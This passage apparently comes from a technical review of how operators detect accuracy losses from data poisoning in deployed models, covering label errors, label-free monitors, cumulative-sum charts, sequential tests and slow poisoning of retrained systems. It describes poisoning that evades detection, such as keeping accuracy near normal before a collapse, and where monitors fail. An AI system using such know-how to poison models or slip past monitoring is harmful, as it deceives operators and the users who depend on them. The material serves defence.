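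Knopov and Shvai recommend equivalence testing for claims of similarity. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter, and may call two models equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 1.5 points, none of the nine pairs would count as equivalent. The closest is the pair for the diagnostic-test task on MedMCQA, where the interval runs from −1.3 to +1.9 points.

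Showing that two training methods are equivalent also takes repeated runs. Knopov and Shvai used ten runs per method to confirm that, in each of two pairs of training settings, the accuracies were within one point of each other. With two runs per method, they would have reached that conclusion only 2% to 4% of the time.

### Losses confined to one group

If accuracy falls by ten points in a group that supplies 5% of cases and does not change elsewhere, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. Detecting that half-point drop with separate samples takes about 81,000 cases per model. Detecting the ten-point drop within the group, from 85% to 75%, takes about 250 cases from that group, or roughly 5,000 if the operator samples at random from all cases.

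*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks designed to cause errors in one part of the population. They need no hidden trigger, because ordinary inputs from the chosen group produce the errors. The damage varies widely between groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) mentions experiments on ten groups in a census dataset in which the loss of accuracy differed by as much as 44%.

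Measuring accuracy separately for each group increases the risk of false alarms. If 20 groups are each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings the total risk back to about 5%, but it raises the number of labelled examples needed per group from about 250 to 470. Repeating the tests every week also increases the chance of a false alarm over time.

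Ignoring multiple comparisons can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

The operator also has to guess which groups to examine. Customer type, language and region are easy to check, but a poisoner may choose a group that matches none of them. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes one way to choose a target, by grouping examples with similar internal representations in the model. An operator can group test cases the same way and look for clusters with unusual accuracy losses. Any such cluster needs a second test on new cases, because the worst of many clusters will look bad by chance.

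Variation between runs can be especially large for comparisons between groups. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated that a speech-recognition study would need 94 training runs per configuration to detect a change in one measure of the gap between speakers with different accents. The estimate is based on only six runs, and the paper interprets 94 as "more than anyone will train".

### Wrong labels in the test set

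Wrong labels make a real drop look smaller. A wrong label counts a correct answer as an error, and occasionally counts an error as correct. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, each question has C possible answers, and the mistakes are unrelated to what the models find difficult. Then

measured drop = real drop × (1 − e × C / (C − 1))

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, a widely used four-choice benchmark, with mistakes concentrated in a few subjects, including professional medicine. At that rate, a three-point drop in accuracy would show up as only 2.7 points. The wrong labels also add random variation, so detecting a fall from 85% to 82% by testing each model on a separate sample would take about 3,600 cases per model instead of 2,400.

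Some test sets have many more label errors. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated audit flagged 26.6% of the 1,047 test labels in a benchmark of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage.

The benchmarks in the medical fine-tuning study have doubtful labels too. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on four medical benchmarks and found 107 questions that every model got wrong. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Of the 107 questions, 48 came from MedMCQA, 42 from PubMedQA and only 12 from MedQA. These labels would do little harm in a paired comparison of two models, because questions that both get wrong drop out.

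Label errors do more damage when they are uneven. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a benchmark that asks vision models whether an object appears in a picture. After the correction, false reports of an object almost doubled for most models on one part of the benchmark, because the old labels had contained the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work that found label errors could lead practitioners to choose the less accurate of two models. The worst case for an operator is a test set labelled through the channel the poisoner uses, as in the spam example.

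When time is short, reviewers should recheck the labels of examples on which the two models differ, because those examples decide the result of a paired test. The reviewers should not know which model gave which answer. Even experts make mistakes when correcting labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* compared its corrections to 100 mathematics questions with another group's and found one disagreement, where an expert in the other group had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

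## Monitoring when correct answers are late, scarce or missing

Detecting a 1.5-point drop in accuracy can take thousands of labelled cases, but many operators get few labels once a model is in service. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) give three reasons. Few people may have the expertise to label a case. The correct answer may be known only years later, as when a model predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Some outcomes can never be observed, such as what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Privacy rules can also stop an operator from keeping or inspecting the inputs.

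When correct answers arrive late, a poisoned model has more time to do harm. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within twelve months has to wait a year for a complete set of labels. The labels that arrive early are a biased sample, because the bank can record a default as soon as it happens but must wait until the twelve months are over to confirm that a borrower hasn't defaulted.

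*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, reports that operators without labels use changes in the inputs and in the model's predictions as stand-ins for accuracy. Most of these methods assume that the model is sound and the inputs are unfamiliar. Poisoning changes the model while the inputs stay the same, so a method that detects drift well may be useless against poisoning.

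### Federated learning

*A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that conventional ways of detecting attacks don't apply in federated learning because the server cannot see clients' data. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that checking the accuracy of clients' models seemed to protect best against poisoned updates. But to do this the server needs a test set, which "may not always be at hand".

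The server can make its own test data instead. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes SafeFL, in which the server builds a synthetic dataset, tests each client's model on it and looks for clients whose errors differ unusually from the rest. The synthetic cases don't have to be very realistic for this, since the server only compares clients with one another. These tests don't measure how accurate the shared model is on users' real inputs.

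Devices can sometimes measure accuracy themselves. A phone keyboard predicts the next word and then records which word the user types, so it could report how often the model was right. Compromised devices could send false reports, but if every device counts equally, many would be needed to hide a loss. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 85% to 82% and the compromised devices all report 100%. They would have to send a sixth of the reports to bring the average back to 85%. If they were only 0.1% of devices, the practical limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for corrupted data, they would raise the average by less than 0.02 percentage points.

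This protection disappears if the server weights each report by the number of cases the device says it tested, because one device could claim a million. Capping that number would restore the protection. Small federations are more exposed, and among ten hospitals, a single dishonest member could hide 1.8 points of the loss.

### Comparing inputs and outputs

The simplest stand-in for accuracy is a comparison of recent inputs with inputs from a time when the model worked well. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the rule as

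δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where P_ref and P_cur are the distributions of the earlier and the recent inputs, δ measures how different they are, and ε is the threshold for an alarm. A hospital might find in this way that its patients had become younger than those in the training data.

A poisoned model receives the same inputs as a sound one would, so a detector that compares input distributions raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate.

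Guan and colleagues also describe comparing the model's outputs over time, such as how often it predicts each class and how confident it is. This needs no labels, and it has a better chance of detecting poisoning because poisoning does change the model. In the earlier spam example, the poisoned filter lets through a shop's messages, which make up 3% of the total. If a sound filter would block 30% of all messages, the poisoned one blocks 27%. With 10,000 messages from before the change and 10,000 from after it, that difference is almost five standard errors.

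The blocked share would also fall if spammers sent less spam. Running the old and new filters on the same messages rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show which filter is right. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A character recogniser that reads some 1s as 7s and an equal number of 7s as 1s still predicts each digit as often as before.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

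Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability and choose the highest, which serves as the model's confidence. If these probabilities are reliable, their average is an estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = average confidence over all cases

A model with an average confidence of 0.85 on 1,000 cases should get about 850 right. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the operator first has to calibrate the model by adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy on labelled validation cases. The usual method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

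In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate a model's confidence separately for each class, because models are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested their tool, MOVAL, on six tasks with natural and medical images, in 6,572 test settings. On real-world classification tasks, its accuracy estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods. That figure does not show how small a drop in accuracy MOVAL can detect.

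Pouget and colleagues use a classifier's confidence to test whether its accuracy has dropped. They train a small second model to predict, from confidence and related signals, whether each of the classifier's answers is correct. They then average these predictions over the labelled test set and over users' unlabelled data. The classifier passes only if a statistical test rules out a drop larger than a chosen margin. They ran about 29,000 experiments on land-use images, online comments and data from genetic experiments. On the land-use images, the test detected every drop of more than 3%.

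These results don't carry over to poisoning. Pouget and colleagues note that their test is unnecessary when users' data come from the same distribution as the test data, because the expected accuracy is then the same on both. This is normally the case for a poisoned model. The reliability of the estimate also depends on the labels used for calibration.

If the calibration labels came through the poisoner's channel, the accuracy estimate is wrong. The spam filter scores 95% on its held-out labels, so calibration brings its average confidence to 95%, while its actual accuracy is 92%. If the labels are trusted, calibration brings the average to 92%. But the operator must already have measured accuracy on the trusted cases to calibrate the filter, so the estimate adds nothing new unless the inputs change.

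*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gives a real example of misleading model confidence, though nobody had poisoned the data. The same kinds of labelling error recur in the training, validation and test data of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. A model trained on it learned the errors and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels. People had to review documents to find the true error rate.

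Some poisoning lowers a model's confidence. If the shop sent 6% of all messages and the poisoner changed half of their labels, the filter would be about 50% confident on those messages instead of nearly 100%. Its average confidence would fall by about three points, which an operator could see by running the old and new filters on the same messages. But confidence can also change for harmless reasons. Guan and colleagues cite a study of kidney-injury models whose predicted probabilities became less reliable over nine years, while the models ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

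*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that unlabelled cases and a model's outputs are not enough to determine the model's accuracy on new data without further assumptions about that data.

### Disagreement between models

Several models that fit the training data equally well may give different answers to unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a method called D3M, which has three steps:

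1. **Train:** The developer trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. Sampling from this range gives many slightly different versions of the model.
2. **Calibrate:** The developer draws a small batch of held-out inputs, compares 5,000 sampled versions with the model's main answers and records the highest rate of disagreement. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much disagreement is normal.
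3. **Deploy:** The operator calculates the same figure for a batch of new inputs. An alarm follows if it is higher than 90% of the normal values, which means that about one batch in ten would cause a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the new inputs came from a different source and were known to make models less accurate. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

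| Inputs in the batch | Heart disease, new hospitals | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Tissue images, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Another test of D3M used models that predicted death within 14 days from the records of more than 200,000 hospital patients. D3M raised few alarms over several years in which the model's performance barely changed, but it did raise them when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 assessed many patients over 85.

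The paper does not give the size of the accuracy drop on the three public datasets, so readers cannot tell from its detection rates how small a drop D3M can find. The rates are probably higher than an operator would achieve. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues chose settings partly by how well they detected the changes in question, which an operator cannot do for poisoning that nobody has found yet. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%.

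A more basic reason D3M would miss most poisoning is that it is calibrated after training, so its baseline for normal disagreement comes from the already poisoned model. If the inputs stay the same, the disagreement does too, and the alarm goes off for about 10% of batches, as it would for a sound model. The mathematical guarantees assume that the inputs have changed and the correct answers to them have not.

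Comparing the deployed model directly with a sound earlier release is more useful. Two models can differ in accuracy only because of inputs to which they give different answers, so

accuracy loss since the earlier release ≤ share of inputs on which the two models disagree

If the two releases give different answers to 0.8% of a large sample of inputs, the new one's accuracy can have fallen by at most about 0.8 percentage points. The operator can calculate this limit without labels. The limit is less helpful after a full retraining. The RoBERTa models that Zhou and colleagues trained with different random seeds disagreed on 5.2% of yes-or-no questions, so the limit there would be 5.2 points.

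### Combining a few trusted labels with many automatic ones

An operator who can afford a few hundred trusted labels can stretch them with automatic labels from another model. The automatic labels will contain mistakes, but the trusted ones show how far those mistakes distort the result. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use an estimate that amounts to

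estimated error rate = T + λ × (A − a)

- *T* is the deployed model's error rate on the cases with trusted labels, judged by those labels.
- *a* is its error rate on the same cases, judged by the automatic labels.
- *A* is its error rate on the much larger set of other cases, judged by the automatic labels.
- *λ* sets how much the estimate relies on the automatic labels. At zero, it ignores them.

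Suppose the operator has trusted labels for 500 cases and automatic labels for those 500 and another 10,000. The model got 90 of the 500 wrong according to the trusted labels, so T is 18%, and 70 wrong according to the automatic labels, so a is 14%. It got 1,500 of the other 10,000 wrong according to the automatic labels, so A is 15%. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 18% + 15% − 14% = 19%, and the estimated accuracy is 81%.

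The benefit is a smaller margin of error. If p and q are the true error rate and the error rate by the automatic labels, n and N the numbers of cases with and without trusted labels, and γ the covariance between the two kinds of error, the variance of the estimate is

λ²q(1 − q) / N + [p(1 − p) + λ²q(1 − q) − 2λγ] / n

The covariance is high when the automatic and trusted labels mark the same answers as wrong. Suppose 55 of the 500 answers are marked wrong by both kinds of label. Then γ = 0.11 − 0.18 × 0.14, or about 0.085. The standard error is 1.72 points with the trusted labels alone, 1.45 points with λ = 1, and 1.35 points with the best value of λ, about 0.67. With that value, the estimate is as precise as one from about 810 trusted labels alone.

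With unlimited automatic labels, the operator in this example would still need about 3,100 trusted labels to detect a 1.5-point drop in accuracy with 80% power, compared with 5,100 without automatic labels. Both figures assume that the reference accuracy is known exactly.

Zhang and colleagues update the estimate at each step, using one trusted label and 15 unlabelled cases. Their method raises an alarm when the average error rate since monitoring began is clearly above its starting level plus a set tolerance. In one test they added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and in another they gave a small language model harder questions. The table shows the step at which the true error rate passed the limit and roughly when the alarms followed.

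| Test | Limit passed | Alarm, trusted labels only | Alarm, combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The automatic labels therefore shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A method with no trusted labels raised no alarm during the photograph test. Better labelling models helped. For the language model, the alarm came at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and at step 509 when a much smaller model did. Zhang and colleagues do not report the smallest drop their method can detect. The only gap they state, between a 50% error rate and a 42% limit in a simulation, is far larger than the losses an operator would be looking for.

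This method is much more robust to poisoning, because the estimate is correct on average however bad the automatic labels are. Suppose the labelling model learned from the same poisoned messages as the spam filter and also accepts the shop's spam. A and a then both miss those errors, but T includes them because it uses the trusted labels. The only loss is some or all of the extra precision. Zhang and colleagues also choose λ from recent data, so that the estimate relies less on the labelling model when it is uninformative.

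The trusted cases must be a random sample of the inputs. The alarm cannot detect poison that was already present when monitoring began, but the operator can still compare the estimated accuracy with that of a control model.

### Choosing which cases to label

Random sampling is an inefficient use of labels when a model is rarely wrong. At 99% accuracy, labeling 100 random examples reveals about one error. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that concentrates labels where errors seem likely and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

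The operator first divides the cases into groups, called strata, such as the classes that the model predicts. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size. Within a group, the operator picks uncertain cases more often than confident ones. An error in a case that was five times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts only one fifth. The formula is

estimated error rate = Σ (group's share of all cases) × (average of z × p / q in the group)

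where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, p is the probability of picking the case at random from its group, and q is the probability actually used.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon simulated this on six datasets. They measured precision but did not test how often the method detects a drop. The last two columns below convert their results into the smallest drop each sample would detect with 80% power if the reference accuracy were known exactly.

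| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Labels | Random labels of equal value | Smallest drop, random labels | Smallest drop, chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.01% | 100 | 900 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Proprietary data | 99.56% | 500 | 3,200 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.17% | 750 | 1,200 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Credit defaults | 81.12% | 500 | 700 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The conversion ignores the extra chance variation from a higher error rate, so the smallest drops for the two very accurate models are optimistic. The gains are still large for those models and modest for the other two. The remaining datasets were smaller. On one of them, a set of breast-cancer cases, picking cases by the model's scores alone was slightly worse than picking at random, but adding the groups made 50 labels as useful as about 80 picked at random.

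The estimate is right on average even for a poisoned model, because the correction uses the known selection probabilities and works even if the model's scores are wrong. But poisoning can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the operator collects 500 labels and picks confident cases at a fifth of the normal rate. The poisoned spam filter is confident about the shop's messages, so the sample will contain about three of them instead of 15, and each will count five times. The standard error for the shop's part of the error rate rises from about 0.8 to 1.7 points, and there is a 5% chance that the sample will include none of its messages. Grouping messages by sender or reserving some of the labels for a purely random sample would prevent this.

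An operator with a sound earlier release can save even more labels by labeling only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree. If they disagree on 5% of inputs, the paired test for a 1.5-point drop takes about 1,700 inputs, but people need to label only the 85 or so disagreements. Detecting a one-point drop would take about 200 labels instead of 3,900. This works well on the poisoned spam filter, because the old release blocks the shop's messages and the new one lets them through.

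### Complaints and business figures

Naveed and colleagues mention user feedback as a form of manual monitoring. Complaints cost nothing to collect and reflect errors on real inputs. Suppose a character-recognition service reads a million characters a day and users complain about one error in a thousand. A fall in accuracy from 85% to 82% would raise weekly complaints from about 1,050 to 1,260. Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 65, so the increase looks easy to detect.

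Complaints track a model's error rate only if the share of errors that people complain about stays steady. A 20% rise in complaints could just as well come from a more visible feedback button or a batch of new customers. Complaints are more informative for very accurate models, because a small loss of accuracy can multiply their few errors. If a model's mistakes tripled, as the digit network's did under the strongest attack, the rise in complaints would be hard to overlook.

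Users also report only the errors they notice. They see spam in their inbox but may never look for a wanted message that the filter has blocked. A poisoner with many accounts can send false complaints or corrections, so feedback is not a trusted label until someone reliable has checked it.

Business figures such as sales and cancellations depend less directly on accuracy, and prices, seasons and competitors also affect them. An operator can remove these influences by giving the old release to a random half of its users and the new release to the rest. Even then, the effect may be too small to detect. If 5% of users normally buy something and the less accurate model lowers this to 4.95%, a test with 80% power needs about three million users in each half.

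## Watching for gradual decline over time

An operator who regularly gets trusted labels, even partly through automatic labeling, can measure accuracy every week and set an alarm for when it falls too far. Random variation will often set off the alarm if the threshold is close to normal accuracy, but a much lower threshold can let a real loss last for months before anyone investigates.

### What an alarm threshold trades off

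Suppose a model's accuracy is 85% and the operator measures it each week on 500 new labelled examples. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so most weekly results will fall between 82% and 88% even if nothing changes.

Testing each result at the 5% level would mean an alarm whenever accuracy came out below 82.4%. A sound model then has a 5% chance of a false alarm every week. Over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one is

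1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

To bring the yearly risk of a false alarm down to about 5%, the operator could divide the weekly risk of 5% by 52, which lowers the threshold from 82.4% to 80.0%. But if accuracy fell to 83% and stayed there, the operator would wait about 31 weeks on average for a weekly result below the new threshold, compared with three weeks for the old one.

Both rules waste information because they test each week separately. Five consecutive weeks near 83% are much stronger evidence of a drop than one such week.

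### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence from successive weeks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives the formula, which for falls in accuracy becomes

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + (μ − x_n) − k)

- *μ* is the model's normal accuracy.
- *x_n* is the accuracy measured in week n.
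- *k* is an allowance that the chart subtracts every week.
- *S_n* is the running total, which starts at zero. The alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold *h*.

The allowance pulls the total back towards zero while accuracy is normal. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a year of high accuracy from offsetting a later loss. The best allowance is half the drop the operator wants to detect. According to Bourazas, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a drop of that size faster.

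In this invented example, accuracy falls from 85% to 83% in week 3. The allowance is 1 point and the threshold is 4.8 points.

| Week | Measured accuracy | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 85.8% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 83.2% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 82.6% | +1.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 83.8% | +0.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 82.6% | +1.4 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 82.8% | +1.2 | 5.0 |

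Weekly accuracy never falls below 82.4%, but the total passes the threshold in week 7. The chart also shows roughly when the change began, which is the week after the total was last zero. Here that is week 3, so the operator would start by checking what went into the model shortly before then.

### How long a two-point drop takes to find

Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average time until a false alarm:

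average weeks ≈ (e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

The allowance k and the threshold h are both in standard errors. Replacing k with k − δ in the same formula gives the average delay in detecting a drop of δ standard errors. With 500 examples a week, an allowance of 1 point is 0.626 standard errors, a threshold of 4.8 points is 3, and a 2-point drop is 1.25. The chart would then raise a false alarm about once every 227 weeks and take 5.4 weeks on average to detect the drop.

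| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| One week below 82.4% | 20 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
| One week below 80.8% | 227 weeks | 12 weeks |
| One week below 80.0% | 1,040 weeks | 31 weeks |
| Cumulative sum above 4.8 points | 227 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| Cumulative sum above 6.4 points | 814 weeks | 7.0 weeks |

At the same false-alarm rate, the cumulative sum detects the drop in less than half the time. The figure of 227 weeks is also consistent with the tables in SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, which list 118 for a slightly smaller allowance and 443 for a slightly larger one.

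A false alarm every 227 weeks still leaves a roughly 20% chance of one in any given year. Raising the threshold to 6.4 points cuts this to about 6% and adds only 1.6 weeks to the detection delay. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review, explains why the added delay is so small. Even for a method given the accuracy before and after the change, the shortest possible delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. In this example, doubling that time adds about 0.9 weeks to the delay.

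In the 5.4 weeks before the alarm, a service that reads a million characters a day would still misread about 750,000 extra characters.

Smaller drops take much longer to detect. The chart with the 4.8-point threshold takes an average of about 3 weeks to detect a three-point drop, 8.6 weeks for 1.5 points, 17 weeks for one point and 51 weeks for half a point. Many of the alarms for half-point drops would have gone off by chance even without a drop.

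If accuracy declines gradually, the chart's total barely rises until the shortfall exceeds the allowance, which takes ten weeks at a tenth of a point per week. Without chance variation, the total would pass 4.8 in week 20, when accuracy would already be two points down. Chance variation tends to trigger the alarm somewhat earlier.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found a similar pattern in anomaly detectors for simulated control tasks. As the drift became stronger, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve, so weak drift went largely undetected. Different settings moved the curve but did not change its shape.

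### What the chart assumes

These figures depend on knowing the model's normal accuracy, μ. If the operator sets μ at 85% but the true figure is 84%, a sound model looks as if it has lost a point, and the chart raises a false alarm about every 17 weeks. If the true figure is 86%, a two-point drop looks like a one-point drop and takes 17 weeks to detect instead of 5.4. Errors of this size are common when normal accuracy is measured on 500 examples. With 5,000 examples the standard error is half a point, but setting μ half a point too high would still cause a false alarm about once a year.

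The weekly results must also be independent of one another. Bourazas describes a chart designed to run for 200 observations between false alarms. If each result has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the chart runs for only 38. With a correlation of −0.5, it runs for 743 and detects real changes more slowly. Accuracy might be positively correlated from one week to the next if a batch of difficult customers stayed for several weeks. The usual remedy is to predict each result from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors.

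For the same reason, the operator needs a fresh random sample each week. Reusing the same 500 examples would repeat the same chance error.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Some operators want a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they monitor. A sequential test provides this. In the simplest version, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the operator keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. To test for a fall from 85% to 83%, each labelled example changes the score as follows:

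- if the model is right, multiply by 0.83 / 0.85
- if the model is wrong, multiply by 0.17 / 0.15

If accuracy stays at 85%, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the operator checks the score after every example.

If accuracy is already two points down when the test begins, an operator who checks weekly would find the drop in about five weeks. But the test's score shrinks while the model is sound, so after a year without a drop it would be so low that a new two-point drop would take roughly another year to find. A cumulative-sum chart is essentially the logarithm of this score, reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The reset keeps the delay short, but it also makes a false alarm certain if the chart runs long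 enough.

Wald's test requires the operator to specify both accuracies in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, remove that requirement. Their alarm goes off when

L_t > U + ε

Here U is an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment, ε is the increase the operator will tolerate, and L_t is a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, computed with a method that keeps it valid at all times simultaneously. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L_t has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

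The examples must be independent, and the measure of error must have a fixed maximum, as the error rate does. Some versions of L_t also assume a constant error rate, while a more conservative version allows it to drift. The labels may arrive late.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared one such bound with an ordinary one that had a 10% error rate for a single look. When they recalculated the ordinary bound as data arrived, its false-alarm rate soon rose above 10%, while the rate for their bound stayed within that limit. Dividing the 10% among the successive looks also controlled false alarms but gave much weaker bounds.

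Their guarantee makes small losses harder to detect. In their simulations, with 1,000 examples from before deployment, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a margin that wide, a lasting two-point drop in accuracy would probably never be detected, even if the operator tolerated no increase in error.

L_t also describes the average error rate since monitoring began. If a model runs well for a year and then loses two points of accuracy, the average error rate will be only one point higher after a second year. The prediction-powered method of Zhang and colleagues tracks the same kind of average, so it also understates recent losses.

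One solution, which the statistician Gary Lorden proposed in 1971, is to start a new sequential test every week and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ weeks. *E-detectors* (2022) improves on this by combining the evidence from tests with different starting dates, so no test has to reach the threshold alone.

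The average time between false alarms is a poor guide to when they happen. An alarm that went off falsely in the first week half the time, and after nine years the other half, would have an average of more than four years. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) and *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) both point out that controlling only the average does not rule out a high chance of an early false alarm.

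*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a method that also limits early false alarms. It starts a new test at every check, adds up the evidence scores of all the tests so far, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold A. The average time to a false alarm is then at least A checks, and the chance of one within the first m checks is at most m/A. With weekly checks, a threshold of 1,040 keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first year to 5% or less.

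### When the reference moves

All of these methods can miss a loss that builds up over several releases if the operator keeps updating the reference. For example, if the operator accepts any release that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last, five releases could take accuracy from 85% to 80% without an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart has the same problem if the operator resets μ to match each new release.

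Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software whose maker proposes a new version at each of 200 steps. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. A new version could be approved with a loss of up to five points on one measure if it was better on the other.

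| Each new version compared with | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No new versions allowed | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| All earlier approved versions | 77.8% | 78.1% |

When each update was compared only with the last approved version, both measures fell by about seven points after an average of about nine updates. Comparing against a fixed reference instead prevented nearly all of this loss.

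If a model has improved since the fixed reference version, a new version can lose some of those gains and still pass the comparison. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions first improved from about 70% on both measures, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared them only with the first version ended at 74.9%, because it kept approving versions that had lost some of the earlier gains. The policies that also compared them with later approved versions ended at about 80%. An operator should therefore test each release against the previous one and a fixed old one, and preferably also against the best release so far.

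Drift makes the comparison with an old release less useful over time. Suppose a release that once had 85% accuracy gets only 81% on today's inputs, while an unpoisoned new release would get 85%. If poisoning cuts the new release to 82%, it still scores a point higher than the old one and passes the test. Running both on archived inputs avoids this problem, but the new release may then do worse just because it has adapted to newer inputs.

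Even a policy that checks every earlier version can fail under drift. Feng and colleagues simulated versions that were worse on average but better at certain times. The policy approved some of them at those times, and the approved model ended at about 63% on both measures, while the original version would have scored 77%.

An operator can replace the fixed release once it has become too old, but each new reference includes any accuracy loss up to that point. These losses accumulate more slowly if the operator replaces the reference every two years instead of at every release. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic checks in between. The full review would be a natural time to choose a new reference.

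### Slow poisoning of retrained systems

Poisoners can exploit regular retraining. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it as possible attacks. The software missed 4% of attacks without poisoning, up to 24% after poisoning during a single week, and 50% after slower poisoning over three weeks. The group's later paper, *Antidote* (2009), confirmed that poisoning could make such a detector much easier to evade and presented a defence.

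These figures count missed attacks. If attacks were rare, missing them would hardly change overall accuracy, so the operator would need to track the miss rate separately.

Some retrained systems are harder to mislead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were fairly robust to slow poisoning.

Steady accuracy does not rule out poisoning either. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) poisoned a CIFAR-10 image model while keeping its accuracy within a normal range, with a drop from 83.4% to 82.1%. A single further update then cut accuracy to 27.7%. The cumulative-sum chart in the worked case would need about 11 weeks on average to detect the initial 1.3-point drop. Any monitor would detect the collapse, but only after the model had been damaged.

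### Losses present from the start

A change detector cannot find a loss that was already there at the first measurement. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with conformal test martingales, which look for changes within a stream of data. They used data on which a classifier was more than ten points less accurate than on its original data. The method missed the problem when all the data came from the changed source, and detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs when 100 normal examples came first. Even after a detection, the evidence can weaken as the changed data become the baseline.

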